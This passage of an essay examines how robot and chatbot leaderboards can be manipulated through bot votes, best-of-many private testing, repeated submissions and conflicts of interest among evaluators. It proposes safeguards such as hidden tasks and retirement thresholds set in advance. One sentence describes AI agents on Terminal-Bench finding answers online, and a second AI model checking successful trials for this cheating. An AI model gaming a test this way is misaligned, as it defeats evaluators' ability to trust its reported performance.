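Chatbot rankings based on blind votes have a similar weakness. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that about a thousand votes could change the order of models in a simulated copy of Chatbot Arena that had no defences against bots. Casting that many votes with real robots would be much more expensive, because each vote requires two physical runs. But a robot ranking also has far fewer honest votes to outweigh the dishonest ones. RoboArena's first study had fewer than a thousand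 comparisons in total.

### Choosing the best of many results

In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study, found that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the result they liked. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The researchers also submitted the same model twice and got ratings of 1069 and 1054.

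LMArena argued in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the study had greatly overstated the effect, and that any substantial gain had to come from a better model. It also pointed out that the two ratings had margins of error of roughly 20 points or more, so a 15-point difference was to be expected.

The margins of error help show how much a company could gain from luck. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a margin of 20 points, the highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about 20 points too high. That raises a model's apparent chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to 53%. LMArena is right that luck alone can't turn a mediocre model into a leader, but an extra 20 points can decide the order of closely matched models, and a small developer with only one entry doesn't get that advantage.

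Arena, as the company now calls itself, still has this reply on its website, including the argument that private testing is good because it helps developers find their best model. That is a reasonable use of private tests, but it would be fairer to everyone else if developers then had to submit their chosen model for a fresh set of votes and publish only that rating.

Some robotics competitions now have rules of this kind. The BEHAVIOR (2026) challenge, which tests long household activities in simulation, forbids teams from running the same task repeatedly and submitting the best attempt. It also hides the leaderboard during the last week and bases final rankings on hidden versions of the tasks.

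Submission limits offer weaker protection. The Embodied Agent Interface Challenge's *Competition Rules* allow each team ten submissions a day during the development phase, which would come to 300 in a month. The table shows how much a team could gain by repeatedly submitting the same policy, if the policy's true success rate is 50% and each submission is tested on 100 new episodes.

| Number of submissions | Expected best score |
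|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 58% |
| 300 | 64% |

A stricter limit reduces this effect, but it gives honest teams fewer chances to find bugs and is hard to enforce. The same rules allow several teams from one institution if they submit independent entries, and organisers may struggle to tell whether the entries are independent.

### Publishing every attempt

*Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) describes RoboColosseum, a plan in partnership with the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face to give developers access to more than 100 physical robots in 140 environments. The robots would range from simple arms to Unitree's G1 humanoids, and every attempt would be published, including the failures.

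The partners plan to offer 10,000 hours of testing. At ten minutes per episode, including scene resets, that would be 60,000 episodes, or about 430 for each environment. That is enough to compare a few policies well in every environment, but not dozens.

Publishing failures would make it harder to pass off one lucky run as typical. O'Shei is more interested in using the recordings to train robots, because they show how an arm slips or catches on something, and curated datasets contain few examples of that. But after a year, a policy might do well in the 140 test environments partly because it had trained on thousands of recordings of other robots there. RoboColosseum could reduce this problem by delaying publication, or by keeping some environments for testing only.

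Open records also can't show what a developer tried elsewhere. A team with its own copy of a test kitchen could practice there for months and submit only its final policy.

### Outside evaluators

Independent testing should prevent developers from choosing which results to report. Y Combinator's company profile *Robocurve* explains that robotics labs usually evaluate their own models, so nobody knows how good anyone else's are. The company wants to run continuous benchmarks as a service. This would help buyers, but a testing company whose customers are robot developers has a reason to avoid upsetting them.

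NVIDIA runs every RoboLab evaluation itself. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us* calls this approach "in many ways the gold standard" because developers can't submit their own runs. The article also notes that the approach limits how many models the ranking can include, and that NVIDIA's newest model was in first place. The model may have deserved its rank, but an outsider can't rule out that NVIDIA's engineers understood the test better than their rivals did.

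RoboDojo excludes companies from running or funding its official evaluations. A non-profit foundation maintains the ranking with help from universities. Excluding companies removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although academics also develop robot policies and may compete in the same ranking. The foundation and universities must also pay for the robots and the people who reset them.

Evaluators can also check winning entries more closely. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes how the benchmark, which tests AI agents on computer tasks, handles agents that find the answers online. Another AI model checks every successful trial for cheating, and developers can dispute its findings. Robotics evaluators could use a similar check when a harness lets a model search the web or read the simulator's files. It would work less well for physical movements, because AI models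 have been unreliable judges of robot videos.

### Automating the work of writing tests

If benchmarks quickly stop being useful, one response is to have AI write new ones. Lai and colleagues reviewed how far researchers have automated each stage of benchmarking, from choosing tasks to diagnosing failures. In the most automated approaches, an AI system proposes tasks, builds the simulated scenes, tries to solve the tasks and revises those that don't work, with limited human supervision.

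The review's main conclusion is that automation often shifts work instead of removing it. Designers spend less time writing tasks and more time checking that the tasks are possible, that the scoring works and that each version of the benchmark is clearly documented. The review compares time and expense only in general terms, because few benchmark papers report budgets or working hours.

Suppose an AI model writes 1,000 household tasks in an afternoon, and 5% of them are impossible because, say, the pan doesn't fit in the cupboard. No robot can then score above 95%. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each task, finding all 50 bad ones will take 250 hours. Checking a random sample would be quicker and would give a good estimate of how many tasks were broken, but it wouldn't identify most of the broken ones.

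Using AI tools to build a benchmark can also expose its hidden tests, and Lai and colleagues recommend checking for this. A model might also find tasks written by a closely related model unusually easy, because both would tend to represent settings such as kitchens in similar ways. Testers could look for this by comparing the model's scores on tasks written by several different models and by people.

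### When raising the bar is fair

People who replace a benchmark after a machine does well on it are often accused of moving the goalposts, sometimes fairly. For example, critics who say that making coffee would show general ability, and then call the task trivial once a robot does it, are rejecting a result they asked for.

A high score can be a sign that the test is poor. When a small model that can't read instructions does about as well on LIBERO as the best policies, researchers have a good reason to want a harder test, whichever company leads. The flaw would be just as serious if every policy had scored badly. Objections deserve more suspicion when people raise them only after a particular system succeeds and don't identify such a flaw.

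People can also relax the criteria for success. Alan Thompson first required average-human reliability for the last point of his countdown, but later required only a single demonstration. Choosing the more generous of two harnesses after seeing both scores would also make success easier to declare.

Setting the rule for retiring tasks in advance is the best way to tell a justified change to a test from an excuse. A tester could announce, for example, that it will retire a group of tasks when systems from two developers each complete 95% of at least 200 trials on hidden layouts. It should also write down what it will conclude when that happens. A later, harder test wouldn't contradict a modest conclusion such as "Robots can do these six tasks in this laboratory." If somebody discovers a flaw before systems reach the threshold, the tester can change the rule, explain why and rescore the old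 results where possible.

Now is a good time for XDOF to set its threshold for Ember-0. 量子位 reports that the company expects models to saturate the benchmark before long, although even GPT-6.2 Astra still fails more than half of its episodes. Setting the threshold early would make it harder to accuse XDOF of choosing a number to suit a particular model.

Retiring RoboDojo-RC's easiest tasks was fair, provided that Robocurve still counts the 97% as a valid result. If the company later said that those tasks had never mattered, it would be changing the standard for success after the fact.

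### Who gains from high and low readings

High scores are valuable publicity. *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* (Feng, 2026) reported that the Chinese company Spirit AI had announced its first place on RoboArena, with 1,924 points to 1,881 for a model from NVIDIA, which had helped develop the benchmark. On a chess-style scale, a 43-point lead would give Spirit AI's model only about a 56% chance of winning a comparison. After XDOF published Astra's Ember-0 result, OpenAI's developer account shared it and the company's president, Greg Brockman, praised the model's robotics skills.

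Low readings have beneficiaries as well.

| Group | Possible gain from a high reading | Possible gain from a low reading |
|---|---|---|
| Robot makers | Customers and investment | More patience from investors when products are late |
| AI labs | Evidence that a new model is worth paying for | Less pressure over job losses and safety |
| Evaluators | Attention, and demand for a harder test | Proof that their test is still useful |
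| Critics | Support for warnings that AI is advancing too fast | Support for the view that companies exaggerate |

*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us* points out that a benchmark needs a feeling of progress to attract a community, so it must be hard but not too hard. A test on which every robot scores zero for three years may be accurate, but few teams will enter it. Designers may therefore prefer tasks that robots are just about to learn, and a collection of these tests will tend to show rapid improvement even if robots still can't do harder household jobs.
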